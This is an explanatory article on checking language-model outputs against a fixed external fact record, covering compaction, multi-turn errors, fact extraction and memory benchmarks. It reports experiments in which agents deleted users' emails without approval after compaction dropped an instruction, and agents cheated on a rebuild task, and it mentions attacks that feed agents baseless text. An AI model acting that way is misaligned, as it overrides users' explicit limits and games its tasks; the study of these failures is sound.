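# Keeping a fixed factual record outside a language model's working context and checking its outputs against it

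## The record, the working context and the check

A large language model generates text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the parameters fixed in training and on the text supplied to the model, called the working context. This context consists of the instructions, the conversation so far, the results of any tools the model has called, and any summaries of earlier material. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* similarly defines context as the tokens included when a model produces output. Context space is limited, and when it runs short, many systems apply compaction, which replaces earlier text with a shorter summary. Facts can be lost or changed as a conversation lengthens.

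Some developers keep important facts in a record outside the model's working context, which the operator treats as authoritative when checking outputs. Each fact is stored as an entry with a source, a date and a status. The record is fixed in the sense that changing it requires a defined write operation, so a remark in the conversation cannot alter it. A checker, which may be an ordinary program or another model, compares the model's outputs with the entries.

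A Canadian small-claims case illustrates the kind of error such a check is meant to catch. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to the chatbot's answer, people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the answer linked to an Air Canada page that ruled out requests after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02. The airline did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, so the program may not have been a language model. Still, the airline had the correct rule in writing, and an answer that contradicted it reached the customer. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the right information elsewhere on the site. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should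 have to check one part of a website against another, a task that a record and a checker shift to the operator.

### From source to verdict

In an invented example, a retailer's contract allows returns within 30 days of delivery. Late in a long support chat, a customer asks whether they can still return a parcel that arrived 45 days ago. The model's reply is "Yes, the return window is 60 days."

The contract is the source. Extraction turns its text into entries, usually with the help of a language model. In this example, extraction happens before any chat begins. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, store each fact as a subject, a predicate, an object and its provenance, or recorded origin. The return rule would become something like "customer returns; time limit; 30 days; contract, clause 7".

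Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a checker that works with logical rules instead. As AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* explains, the product extracts variables and if–then rules from a document such as a staff handbook. Product return rules are among the domains it suggests. In its notation, where the arrow means "if … then", the contract clause would yield roughly this:

```
(=> (<= daysSinceDelivery 30) returnAllowed)
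(=> (> daysSinceDelivery 30) (not returnAllowed))
```

These rules are now the record. Developers can keep editing a draft, but the deployed checker can use a numbered version that nobody can alter.

During the chat, the model generates its reply from the working context, which may or may not include a copy of the record. The checker then compares the reply's atomic claims, short statements that each assert one thing and can be true or false on their own, with the entries in the record. In the AWS product, several language models first translate the exchange into the policy's variables. In this example, `daysSinceDelivery = 45` is a premise from the customer and `returnAllowed = true` is the claim in the reply. A solver, a program that tests logical formulas for consistency, then compares the claim with the rules. AWS calls the solver's check mathematically sound but warns that the translation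 may contain errors, so the guarantee covers only claims that the language models translated correctly. The share of models that agree on a translation serves as a confidence score.

The check classifies each claim as supported, not supported, or not addressed by the record. The usefulness of these verdicts depends on what the record contains.

| Contract | Entry in the record | Model's reply | Verdict | Result |
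|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 days | 60 days | not supported | the error is caught |
| 30 days | 60 days | 60 days | supported | the error passes |
| 30 days | none | 60 days | not addressed | the claim remains open |

The check catches the error in the top row however long the chat has run. The record entry was never part of the conversation, so summarizing the conversation could not have dropped or changed it.

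In the middle row the mistake happened during extraction, and some safeguards against that exist. *LEDGER* (Islam, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory for coding agents, which are language models that work on software by calling tools. A model proposes facts, and fixed rules decide which of them count. The system keeps a proposed fact only if its value appears as text in the message or document it came from. That test would stop a 60 that the extracting model had made up, but not a 60 copied from a neighbouring clause, such as one giving customers 60 days to report defects. Islam and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and most of their guarantees explicitly assume that extraction was correct. Once the wrong value is in the record, the checker accepts a reply that contains the same error and marks a correct reply of 30 days as not supported.

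Systems differ in how they handle a missing entry, the case in the bottom row. The memory that Islam and colleagues built abstains and gives a reason, for instance that no known fact matches the question. *LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) puts a gate in front of a customer-service agent's actions. If a rule requires explicit evidence and the record has none, the gate sends the action back; otherwise it does not treat the missing evidence as a violation. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims the right to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the AWS checker may return a verdict of "valid". It will probably list the fake note among the parts it could not translate, but an application will miss this warning unless it looks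 at that list.

### What happens to a flagged output

The AWS checker returns findings but leaves any blocking to the application built around it. When a reply contradicts the rules, AWS recommends withholding it and then either blocking it or sending the violated rules back to the model for a rewrite. If the reply's truth depends on something unstated, such as the delivery date, the application can ask the customer or add a caveat.

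Uddin and colleagues give their gate more power because it screens actions that change something outside the conversation, such as issuing a refund. It can allow the call, remove it and tell the model which rule it broke, or refuse the requested action. The gate never repairs a call or looks up missing information. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) describes a gate that requires the agent to get confirmation from a person before acting on a proposal the user has not accepted.

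Automatic retries suit the top row of the table but do harm in the middle row, where the record wrongly contains 60 and a retry would push a model that had correctly answered 30 towards the wrong number. Only someone who opens the contract can find out whether the reply or the entry is wrong, which is a good reason to send repeated disagreements about the same entry to an employee.

### Oversight and memory aids

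Storing facts outside the context does not by itself provide oversight. Anthropic recommends that agents on long tasks write notes to a file and read them back later, and describes a Claude model playing Pokémon that kept tallies this way over thousands of game steps. Such notes help the model continue its work, but the model that might make the mistake also writes them. If it wrote "returns: 60 days" in its file after a confused exchange, a later answer with the same error would match the file and pass the check.

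The store becomes a means of oversight only when the overseen model's conversation cannot alter the record used to check the model's outputs and a person can inspect that record.

The first condition depends on who can change an entry. In the system of Islam and colleagues, the assistant's own messages can never set or change a value. User messages, tool results and code changes rank highest in trust, above documents, which makes sense for programmers who know their own setup. With the same ranking at the retailer, a customer who typed "the return window is 60 days" would outrank the contract and replace the entry. The ranking should depend on who has the authority to settle the fact. For a return policy, that is the retailer, so the support chat should have no write access. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, an organisation can make a shared memory store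 read-only for its agents, and an audit log shows which agent and session each memory came from.

Inspection matters because a person with the contract open can see the error in the middle row, which the checker cannot detect. AWS generates a "fidelity report" for each extracted policy. The report links every rule to numbered lines of the source document and scores how completely and accurately the rules cover it. It is meant for subject experts who cannot read formal logic. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026) presents the same links as a way for users to review rules against content they already know. In the example, a reviewer would see a rule with 60 in it beside a clause with 30.

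A system can use its record both to make facts easier for the model to read and to check the model's outputs, which makes its test results harder to interpret. Uddin and colleagues copy their whole record into the prompt before each model call and also use it in the gate that checks outputs. They wrote no gate rules for 20 telehealth tasks, so the record served only as a memory aid. The three models they report for that domain still improved, with Kimi K2.5 rising from 11.3% to 18.8% on a score that averages success in a single trial with success in all of four trials. Part of such a system's benefit can therefore come from making the record easier to read rather than from the check.

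### The difference from retrieval-augmented generation

Retrieval-augmented generation is the most familiar way to connect a language model to outside text. The system searches a collection for passages relevant to a question and places them in the working context before the model answers. *Aegix Pulse* (2026) lists two advantages: operators can update the knowledge without retraining the model, and the information behind an output is easier to trace.

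All of this happens before the model generates its answer. For the retailer, the system would fetch the 30-day clause and add it to the model's context, which would make a correct answer more likely. But the method doesn't require comparing the finished answer with the clause, so if the model outputs 60 anyway, the reply goes out. The search can also fetch the wrong passage. Zahn and Chana found that retrieval by similarity of meaning gave fully accurate answers on an ordinary collection of up to 10,000 drug facts, but on a set of facts built to be nearly identical in wording, the top result was correct only 20% of the time. A retailer with almost the same return clause for several product groups has a collection like the second one.

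The two methods combine easily because a checker also has to find the right entry and may use the same kind of search. The search index is separate from the record. In the system that *Aegix Pulse* describes, a relational database holds the authoritative facts, and the developers can rebuild the index from them.

### Three kinds of record

Records differ in how they come about, and this determines where their errors come from.

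The simplest record is the original document, kept unchanged. The retailer stores the signed contract, and the checker compares each claim with its text. Nothing is extracted from the contract, so nobody can extract 60 by mistake. But the checker has to interpret the contract every time, finding the right clause and deciding whether it covers the customer's situation.

With extracted facts, interpretation happens once, when a model or a person writes "30 days" into an entry. Later checks can be as simple as comparing two numbers, but a mistake in the entry affects every check that uses it. Keeping the original source beside the extracted facts, with links between them, lets reviewers trace each entry back to its source.

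Software can also write the record directly as events occur. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the company's hosted service for agents, which keeps a log called the session outside the model's context window. The software only appends to this log, so compacting the context leaves the log intact. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, the log contains every model call, tool call and result, which is enough to reconstruct a whole run. Uddin and colleagues also use a program, with no language model involved, to copy the results of successful look-ups into set places in their record. If the agent changes an order, this record doesn't show the change until the agent looks the order up again.

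A log of this sort is strong evidence of what happened but weak evidence of anything else. The session log of the support chat would prove that the model's reply contained "60 days", but it could show whether that figure was correct only if a tool had fetched the contract term during the chat.

The ideas behind these records are older than language models. Database researchers had to deal with data copied from one collection into another, and Buneman and Tan, in *Why and Where*, described provenance as where a piece of data came from and how it arrived in the database. In *PROV-Overview*, a document from the web standards body W3C, Groth and Moreau (2013) added the people involved and the purpose of judging quality, reliability and trustworthiness. The idea of a single authoritative copy comes from commercial law. A U.S. Code provision from 2000 requires certain electronic documents for loans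 secured by property to have one copy that is unique, identifiable and, with listed exceptions, unalterable. Every other copy must be recognisable as a copy, and every revision as authorised or unauthorised. Truth-maintenance systems, developed in artificial intelligence research, keep track of the facts each conclusion rests on. *Grounded Continuation* (2026), a verifier for conversations, does something similar by registering the entries selected for a question as dependencies before the model answers.

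## How facts are lost or altered in the working context

A fact from early in a conversation can stop influencing later outputs in two ways. Compaction may remove it from the working context, or it may still be there when the model generates a conflicting answer because of an early guess, a later remark or a mistake in one of its own replies. A larger context window helps only with removal.

### Early guesses that persist

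Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested language models on tasks whose details the user supplies bit by bit. They took just over 600 complete instructions from existing tests and split each one into pieces. One is a school maths problem about how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he builds 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only when Jay will be ready for the snowball fight, then gives the numbers in later messages, with at most one piece per message.

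Fifteen models attempted six kinds of task, including code, database queries and maths, with a cheaper model playing the user and giving each task in pieces over several messages. Over more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores were on average 39% lower, in relative terms, than when the same tasks were given in one message. When the models received all the pieces at once as a bulleted list, they kept 95% of their original score, so splitting the tasks had lost little information. The simulation favoured the models, because a conversation ended as soon as any answer was correct.

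Most of the decline came from inconsistency. The scores of the best runs dropped by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled. Laban and colleagues attribute this partly to models proposing full solutions too early, with assumptions in place of missing details, and then relying on those solutions when the real details arrive. A support model that assumed a 60-day return window in its first reply could keep using that figure after a tool had fetched the 30-day clause.

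Reminders recovered some of the lost performance. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with the full instruction and 59.1 with the split one. Repeating all earlier pieces in every message raised the score to 65.3, and restating everything once at the end raised it to 76.6. If a record were used only to feed facts back into the context, many such errors would probably remain for a checker to find.

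### Results on the models of 2026

The drop persists in newer models, though it varies a lot by task. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, reran the experiment with five models on the full set of 627 split instructions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the drop was 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.164 for Grok 4.5, compared with 0.193 for the older GPT-4o.

In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted 414 of the tasks and scored only the final reply. The average for eight models fell from 91.7% to 55.4%. On coding tasks, the newest models' scores barely changed. GPT-5.6 Luna went from 96% to 93%, and Gemini 3.7 Flash stayed at 99%. But on database queries, those two models and Claude Sonnet 5 all fell from 94% or more to about 42%. The three models' nearly identical final scores suggest that the way the tasks were split or scored explains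 part of the fall.

In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) also had the simulated user change details and switch tasks. After six such steps, GPT-5.5's score fell from 99.0% to 80.5% in maths, but only from 86% to 80% in software repair.

Training can close much of the gap, at least in small models. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models to respond to information given in pieces as they would if it came in a single message. This recovered 92–100% of single-message performance. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that the models are capable of the task but misread what the user wants. If they are right, this source of error should shrink as developers train for it.

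### Mistakes the model builds on

Every reply becomes part of the context for the next one, so a model can treat its own earlier error as fact. To test this, Li and colleagues replayed finished conversations with the same user messages, but replaced one of the model's replies with "Acknowledged" and had the model regenerate its later replies. They chose 237 conversations in which the split instruction had led to a worse result. In 63.7% of them, at least one such replacement improved the outcome.

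That figure overstates the effect, because each conversation offered about six replies to replace and a fresh attempt sometimes succeeds by luck. In a control with 40 conversations and one model, replacing a reply scored an average of 0.085 higher on the 0-to-1 scale than only regenerating the later replies, a real but modest effect.

Deleting all the model's earlier replies is a poor remedy. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, it fixed 303 of 595 failures but turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. The harm was greatest on coding tasks, perhaps because the earlier replies contained usable code. A system needs to identify which statement is wrong, and to do that it needs something to check the statements against.

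### Proposals treated as decisions

A remark can displace an earlier fact even if the user takes the remark back. In one conversation from *You Changed Your Mind*, a customer buying four bags suggests two instead, then decides against the change, so the correct total is still $300. Across all tasks, adding a rejected proposal lowered average accuracy from 55.4% to 47.4%. Replacing the proposal with two neutral clarifying questions lowered it to 51.0%, so extra conversation accounts for roughly half of the loss. But the rejected content appeared in 60% of the new wrong answers.

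Models also make the opposite error, keeping a requirement the user has replaced. When the user accepted the change, accuracy was 49.9%, and 31% of the new errors contained the old requirement. Accuracy was also lower when the proposal and its rejection were in a single message, at 84.2% rather than 91.7%. The drop was larger in longer conversations, where four rejected proposals lowered accuracy by an average of 20.8 points for four of the models, while four clarifications lowered it by 8.1.

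Nobody in this experiment tries to persuade the model of anything false. A customer who keeps insisting on 60 days, or a tool that returns an outdated figure, would push the model harder towards the wrong value. *Grounded Continuation* cites attacks on deployed agents that do this deliberately, using text that fits the current exchange but has no basis in what was established earlier in the conversation. A fixed record stays the same even though such text can influence the model's reply.

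### Facts lost in compaction

Zahn and Chana had Claude compress 2,000 invented drug measurements from 111,000 characters to about 3,000, then asked it for 20 of them. Claude gave the correct value for 40% and said it did not have the information for the other 60%, rather than making up values.

The heavy loss is credible, but the 40% figure is not. A 3,000-character summary that preserved 800 facts would have fewer than four characters for each, too few for a drug's name, let alone its value. The paper's comparison of models also contradicts the figure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recalled nothing after five-fold, ten-fold or twenty-fold compression, and the best model, Claude Opus, recalled 15% after ten-fold compression.

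The finding that Claude invented nothing rests on the same 20 questions. A model that made up one answer in ten would still invent nothing in 20 questions about 12% of the time. Whether a model invents answers or admits gaps matters for the design of a checker, because only a confident wrong value misleads the reader.

Summaries can also distort facts. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped each task partway, had one of twelve models compress the history to about a tenth of its length, and let the agent continue from the summary. The agent then succeeded in 56.7% of cases on average, and in 68.5% with the best summariser, Claude Opus 5. Some runs may have failed because the agent could take no more steps than the original run had needed. But among the failed runs that ended early, more than half of the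 summaries had presented an open hypothesis as a settled conclusion.

The damage from compaction also depended on where the agent's progress was stored. In web research, where the findings existed only in the context, success fell from 52.9% to 34.6% when compaction came late in the task instead of early. In coding, success rose from 64.0% to 86.1% with later compaction, partly because the finished work was already in files that compaction does not change.

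### Instructions lost in compaction

Rules and decisions are easy to lose because an agent can often carry on without them. Zahn and Chana scattered 20 unusual project decisions through an 88-turn conversation. One set a limit of seven retries, where three would be normal. Averaged over five runs, 91% of the decisions survived one round of compaction, 62% survived two and 46% survived three. The model continued confidently, using ordinary defaults in place of the lost decisions.

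The paper promotes its own external store, and its corresponding author, Zahn, is listed as an independent researcher but gives a company email address. This makes results from other groups important, and two such results support the general finding.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) inserted user instructions into histories of about 100,000 tokens, and on average only 17% survived a single compaction. Length probably explains much of the difference from Zahn and Chana's 91%. Their conversation had 23,000 characters (perhaps 6,000 tokens). In one of the collections Wang and colleagues used, about 90% of instructions survived when the history was 10,000 tokens long.

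They also showed that losing an instruction can lead an agent to act against it. A user asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until told to. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30. The summary had dropped the instruction in 28 of those 30. Repeating the instruction after compaction cut the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13, so the agent sometimes broke the rule even when it was visible. Keeping a separate list of instructions and attaching it to each summary preserved over 90% of them in the main tests.

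Losses were smaller in real coding sessions. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) extracted 269 user instructions from 44 sessions and found that 81% survived the next compaction. The summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

Ordinary performance scores can hide this loss. In another test by Salle and colleagues, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing from the first summary and about two from the tenth, although Claude Opus 4.6 lost far fewer than GPT-5.3-Codex. Yet more frequent compaction barely changed the task scores of the two models that had million-token windows and compacted regularly. The agents that cheated had started before the first compaction, so the missing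 rules did not cause them to start. The email experiment is better evidence that lost instructions lead to harm.

### Long contexts without compaction

For systems that never need to compact their context, the strongest evidence against a separate store comes from Zahn and Chana themselves. They put up to 7,000 facts into the context of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and asked for individual values. At 7,000 facts, which filled 97.5% of its 200,000-token window, the model made no errors in any of five runs, though one run slipped to 97% at 3,000 and 5,000 facts. It also made no errors on 1,000 facts with nearly identical wording. The window could not hold 8,000 facts, but current models with million-token windows have room for many more. A good model hardly needs a separate store to look up single facts that fit in its window, except to save money.

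Those questions each named one fact and asked for its value. The same paper also has 19 questions that require combining two facts. With all 500 facts in its context, the model answered six of these correctly, compared with fifteen when the system fetched the relevant facts from an external store. The difference is large, though the sample is small. *Slipstream* (2026) cites earlier research in which accuracy fell by 13.9% to 85% as the context grew, even though all the relevant information was still present. For this reason, many agents compact their context well before the window is full.

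Even when the context is short and complete, a model's answer may not follow from it. *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by up to 65% when the details came over several turns, even though the whole conversation was available to the model. Models trained to keep a short running memory did better than those trained on the full history. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that retrieving facts from outside the context improved answers overall, but every retrieval method still did worse on average when the question arrived in pieces.

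So when the context has not been compacted, the main reason to keep a record is to check replies against it, which works whatever guess or withdrawn remark influenced the reply. In the snowball problem, a checker would catch an answer that gives Jay's rate as 25 an hour, but not an arithmetic mistake.

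## Extracting facts into the record, and how often it goes wrong

A checker can catch a wrong hourly rate or return window only if the right one was extracted into the record. When researchers tested systems that extract facts from long conversations, most missed more than half of the facts and also stored claims the conversations did not support.

### From a passage to an entry

Suppose on Tuesday 3 March 2026 a customer called Maria Lopez writes to the retailer's support chat: "The kettle arrived yesterday. My sister may swap it for the blue one if the price is the same." The support model offers to arrange an exchange and writes that it will reserve a blue kettle at the nearest shop because she prefers to collect her orders. Lopez has never said she prefers this, and her next message is about something else.

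The system first selects what to record. The delivery date matters because the return period runs from it, and the possible exchange may matter too. Each selection is a guess about what later questions will need, as *Spatial Metaphors for LLM Memory* (2026) points out. In *MemReader*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to make this choice explicitly. It can write an entry, hold back an incomplete fact until more details arrive, search older entries for what a pronoun refers to, or ignore the message.

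The next step is to split the selected text into atomic claims. Here the delivery is one claim and the exchange is another. The condition about the price must stay with the exchange, because on its own it would become the false claim that the two kettles cost the same.

Each claim also needs enough context to be understood on its own. Adding that context is called decontextualisation. Someone who reads "the kettle arrived yesterday" a week later can't tell who the customer was or what day it arrived. According to *Document-level Claim Extraction and Decontextualisation for Fact-Checking* (2024), earlier methods mostly extracted whole sentences and skipped this step, which left claims that nobody could check. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) presents a tool, Claimify, that puts added context in square brackets, because inferred content is less reliable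 than what the source states. In that style, the delivery claim would read "The kettle [ordered by Maria Lopez] arrived [on 2 March 2026]". When the missing context can't be found, the prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) lets the model answer "Cannot be decontextualized" instead of guessing. The prompt also has the model add context before splitting the sentence, which helps each piece keep the right names and dates.

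Next the system fits the claim to a schema, a set of fields and relation names, and attaches the passage it came from:

```
subject:    kettle ordered by Maria Lopez
relation:   delivery_date
object:     2026-03-02
source:     support chat, 3 March 2026, customer's message
quotation:  "The kettle arrived yesterday."
status:     current
```

The schema has no place for "may" or "if the price is the same", so the exchange needs two more fields, one for certainty and one for the condition.

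The last step is to test the entry against its passage before adding it to the record. In *CoEM* (2026), the quotation must match the source exactly, and a separate model must judge it likely enough that the entry must be true if the quoted text is. If one new entry in a batch fails, the system rejects the whole batch. Checking the delivery date also requires the date of the message, because "yesterday" alone doesn't establish 2 March. A stricter rule that requires the value itself to appear in the source, like the one Islam and colleagues use, would reject this correct entry.

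### Errors in extraction

The same two messages can produce many wrong entries.

| Error | What the record would contain |
|---|---|
| Omission | Nothing about the delivery |
| Distortion | Lopez's sister may return the kettle for a refund |
| Lost qualifier | Lopez's sister is swapping the kettle for the blue one |
| Wrong speaker | Lopez's sister told the shop that the kettle had arrived |
| Wrong time | The kettle arrived on 3 March 2026 |
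| Invention | The kettle is faulty |
| Assistant's suggestion recorded as a fact about the user | Lopez prefers to collect her orders |

Checking each entry against its source passage should catch most of these errors, but not omissions, which leave no entry to check. The entry about collecting orders can also pass, because the support model did write that Lopez prefers to collect them, so the quotation is exact and entails the entry. To catch this error, the system has to record who said what and, like the one Islam and colleagues built, reject facts that only the assistant has stated.

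Several errors often occur together. *Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) describes a test conversation in which Sharon Brown hopes to set up a sports academy and, separately, has a supportive circle of friends. The memory system recorded that she was building the academy with their support. It had recorded a hope as an activity and invented a link between the academy and her friends.

*MemGuard* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) traced wrong answers about a set of long conversations to the earliest stage that had failed. When the conversation did not contain the answer but the system gave one anyway, 97.7% of the errors began when the system wrote its entries. When the conversation did contain the answer, 63.8% of the errors began later, when the system searched its entries. Assigning errors to the earliest failure inflates the share for writing, but that rule alone is unlikely to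 explain a gap this large.

### The HaluMem benchmark

Most tests of memory systems score only the final answers, so they cannot show whether a wrong answer began with a bad entry. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) test extraction, updating and answering separately in their benchmark, *HaluMem*. They invented 20 users, gave each a profile and a series of life events, and had language models write the users' conversations with an assistant. The medium set has 30,073 rounds of dialogue (about 160,000 tokens per user), 14,948 reference facts and 3,467 questions. The long set adds unrelated material, such as maths problems, to reach about a million tokens per user. Human annotators reviewed 700 sessions and judged 95.7% of the reference items correct, so even a perfect system might lose a few points to errors in the reference data.

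After each session, GPT-4o compares the system's new entries with the reference facts. The main measures of extraction are:

```
recall = reference facts extracted correctly / reference facts
accuracy = sum of the scores of all extracted entries / extracted entries
false-memory resistance = distractors ignored / distractors planted
```

Recall falls when the system omits facts, and accuracy falls when it writes entries that are wrong or unsupported. The distractors are 2,648 false statements about the user that the assistant makes and the user never confirms, like the remark about Lopez's orders. For updating, the benchmark counts the required changes that the system made correctly, made wrongly or missed. For answering, GPT-4o receives the 20 most relevant entries for each question, and the benchmark counts correct answers, false answers and questions left unanswered because an entry was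 missing.

Chen and colleagues tested five memory products: Mem0 (in two versions), Memobase, Supermemory, Zep and MemOS. On the medium set, MemOS recalled 74% of the reference facts, and the others, excluding Zep, recalled between 15% and 43%. They could not measure extraction for Zep because it offers no way to list the entries from one session. Accuracy was below 62% for every system. MemOS made 62% of the required updates correctly, Zep 47% and the rest at most 26%, largely because a system cannot update a fact it never stored. Every system answered fewer than 70% of the questions correctly.

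MemOS achieved its high recall partly by storing 71,793 entries, nearly five for every reference fact, and it accepted 55% of the distractors. Memobase ignored 81% of the distractors, but it also missed most of the true facts. A system that stored nothing would score 100% on this measure, called false-memory resistance. On the long set, the standard version of Mem0 recalled only 3% of the facts, and its false-memory resistance rose to 88%.

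The benchmark's F1 score doesn't fully reflect this problem. It combines recall with "target precision", which scores only the entries that match a reference fact, so invented entries that match nothing don't lower the score. MemOS gets an F1 of 79.7% on the medium set, but would get 66% if the formula used accuracy instead of target precision.

Six of the nine authors work for MemTensor, the company that makes MemOS. They ran the competing products themselves, with special settings for some. They published a low resistance score for their own product, which is evidence of their honesty. But researchers often copy the competitors' scores into later papers instead of repeating the runs, so much of the ranking still depends on runs by one team with a stake in the result.

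### Results from later in 2026

Newer systems have beaten many of these scores. MemReader-4B is the larger model from Kang and colleagues, who are also at MemTensor. *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) presents MOSAIC, which stores entries as a network of linked people, things and events. The table compares both with four of the original systems on the medium set.

| System | Recall | Accuracy | Distractors ignored | Questions answered correctly |
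|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 53.0% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 60.8% | 51.8% | 54.1% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 32.3% | 80.8% | 35.3% |
| MemOS | 74.1% | 59.6% | 44.9% | 67.2% |
| MemReader-4B | 96.6% | 92.0% | 19.2% | 57.0% |
| MOSAIC | 83.9% | 72.0% | 69.7% | 73.1% |

MemReader-4B misses almost nothing, but it also stores four out of five false statements by the assistant (distractors). This is easy to overlook in Kang and colleagues' results because their table marks low resistance to distractors as good, the reverse of the benchmark's definition. The model also led to fewer correct answers than MemOS, although part of that gap may come from using GPT-4.1-mini instead of GPT-4o to answer and judge. The distractor score matters a great deal when outputs are checked against the record, because the checker will treat every stored distractor as true.

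MOSAIC has the best balance and was the first of these systems to answer more than 70% of the questions correctly. It ran on Qwen3.5-Plus, a model from February 2026, while the scores for the older systems come from the original paper, so some of the improvement may come from the newer model.

Searching the unprocessed conversations can work as well as extracting facts from them. In *Beyond Static Summarization*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) got 74.1% of answers right on HaluMem by searching the raw text, but only 50.7% after a single pass of extraction had reduced it from 157,000 tokens to about 12,800. On two other collections, their own extraction system beat searching the raw text, by 72.1% to 65.1% and by 77.6% to 63.6%. Extraction makes the record smaller and easier to check, but the operator can recover what it leaves out only by keeping the source.

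### One relation under several names

A program can look up entries reliably only if the record uses one name for each relation. If the record has some birthplaces under `birth_place` and others under `was_born_in`, a search for `birth_place` misses the second group, and the system seems to lack facts that are in the record. This inconsistency is called schema drift.

In *Attention Is Not Retention*, Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026) gave three models ten facts in ordinary sentences and asked for an entity, a relation and a value for each. They set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the expected relation name for 70% of the facts, GPT-5.2 for 60% and GPT-4o-mini for 50%. Putting all ten facts in one request, so that each model could see its earlier choices, raised each GPT model's score by ten percentage points and left Claude's unchanged.

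These scores measure how often the model used the names the researchers expected, which the prompt did not give. A model that stored every birthplace under `was_born_in` would be consistent but still be marked wrong every time. With only ten facts, each name shifts the score by ten points.

From such scores, Zahn and colleagues calculate how quickly a whole record becomes inconsistent. If each extraction has a probability *p* of producing a wrong name, the chance that all names are right after *T* extractions is

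```
(1 - p)^T
```

With *p* = 0.3, the chance is 49% after two extractions, 8% after seven and about 1 in 55 million after fifty.

The formula assumes that the errors are independent, which is doubtful. At temperature zero, a model that reads the same sentence twice should produce nearly the same name. If a model always used the same name for a given relation, whether right or wrong, the exponent would be the number of different relations, not the number of extractions. Fifty entries that cover only two relations would then have a 49% chance of all matching the expected names, and a single alias linking `was_born_in` to `birth_place` would fix every misnamed birthplace entry. Real records probably fall between full independence and full consistency, because people phrase the same fact in different ways and the wording influences the name.

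The expected number of wrong names, *pT*, is a more useful figure, and the formula holds whether or not the errors are independent. At *p* = 0.3, fifty extractions would produce about 15 wrong names, which is a nuisance, but the other 35 or so entries would still be usable.

A closed schema removes much of the problem. If the software accepts only `birth_place`, the model cannot write `was_born_in`. Zahn and colleagues reply that the relations an agent needs for open-ended tasks cannot all be listed in advance. For a user who likes dark mode, it might create `ui_preference`, `display_mode` or `prefers_dark_mode`. But their own remedy also uses a vocabulary fixed in advance, so it has the same limit. The 100% consistency they give for it follows from the design, not from a test. A retailer with a known set of contract terms can list the relations it needs. The model can still choose the wrong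 one, for instance by recording the 60-day limit for reporting defects as the time limit for returns, and that entry would look valid.

Researchers disagree about whether structured entries are easier to find than the original sentences. Zahn and colleagues stored 16,309 facts from Wikipedia and searched them by similarity of meaning. The top result was correct for 45.7% of questions with structured entries and 4.1% with the original sentences. *Spatial Metaphors for LLM Memory* argues that rewording a fact makes it harder to find, because it removes the words a user is likely to repeat in a question. The Wikipedia questions came from templates, so they probably matched the structured entries better than real users' questions would.

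### Checking entries before writing them

A second pass over the source can find both missing facts and false entries. In ProMem, Yang and colleagues' system, one model drafts the entries while another lists the events in the same conversation. The system adds any event that doesn't closely resemble a draft entry. A small model trained to judge entailment then compares each entry with the most relevant message. If the message doesn't support the entry, the system splits it into atomic facts, and a language model corrects or discards the unsupported ones.

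On HaluMem, this raised recall from 54.0% with a single pass to 81.4%, and correct answers from 50.6% to 63.4%. Much of the gain in recall came from the search for missing events, without which recall was only 69.5%. Removing the truth check had a smaller effect on the correctness of the entries, which fell from 94.7% to 93.4%. But this score, reported as "accuracy", is the benchmark's target precision, which leaves out most inventions. The benefit is clearer in the answers, where removing the check raised the share of questions answered with false information from 17.4% to 21.4%. The whole process took about four model calls and 21 seconds per session, which is modest for entries that a system may use many times.

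Developers can also use verification in training. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) describes using a verifier's feedback to train a model to write entries. The model recalled 56.7% of the facts in HaluMem's medium set, more than Mem0 but far fewer than ProMem.

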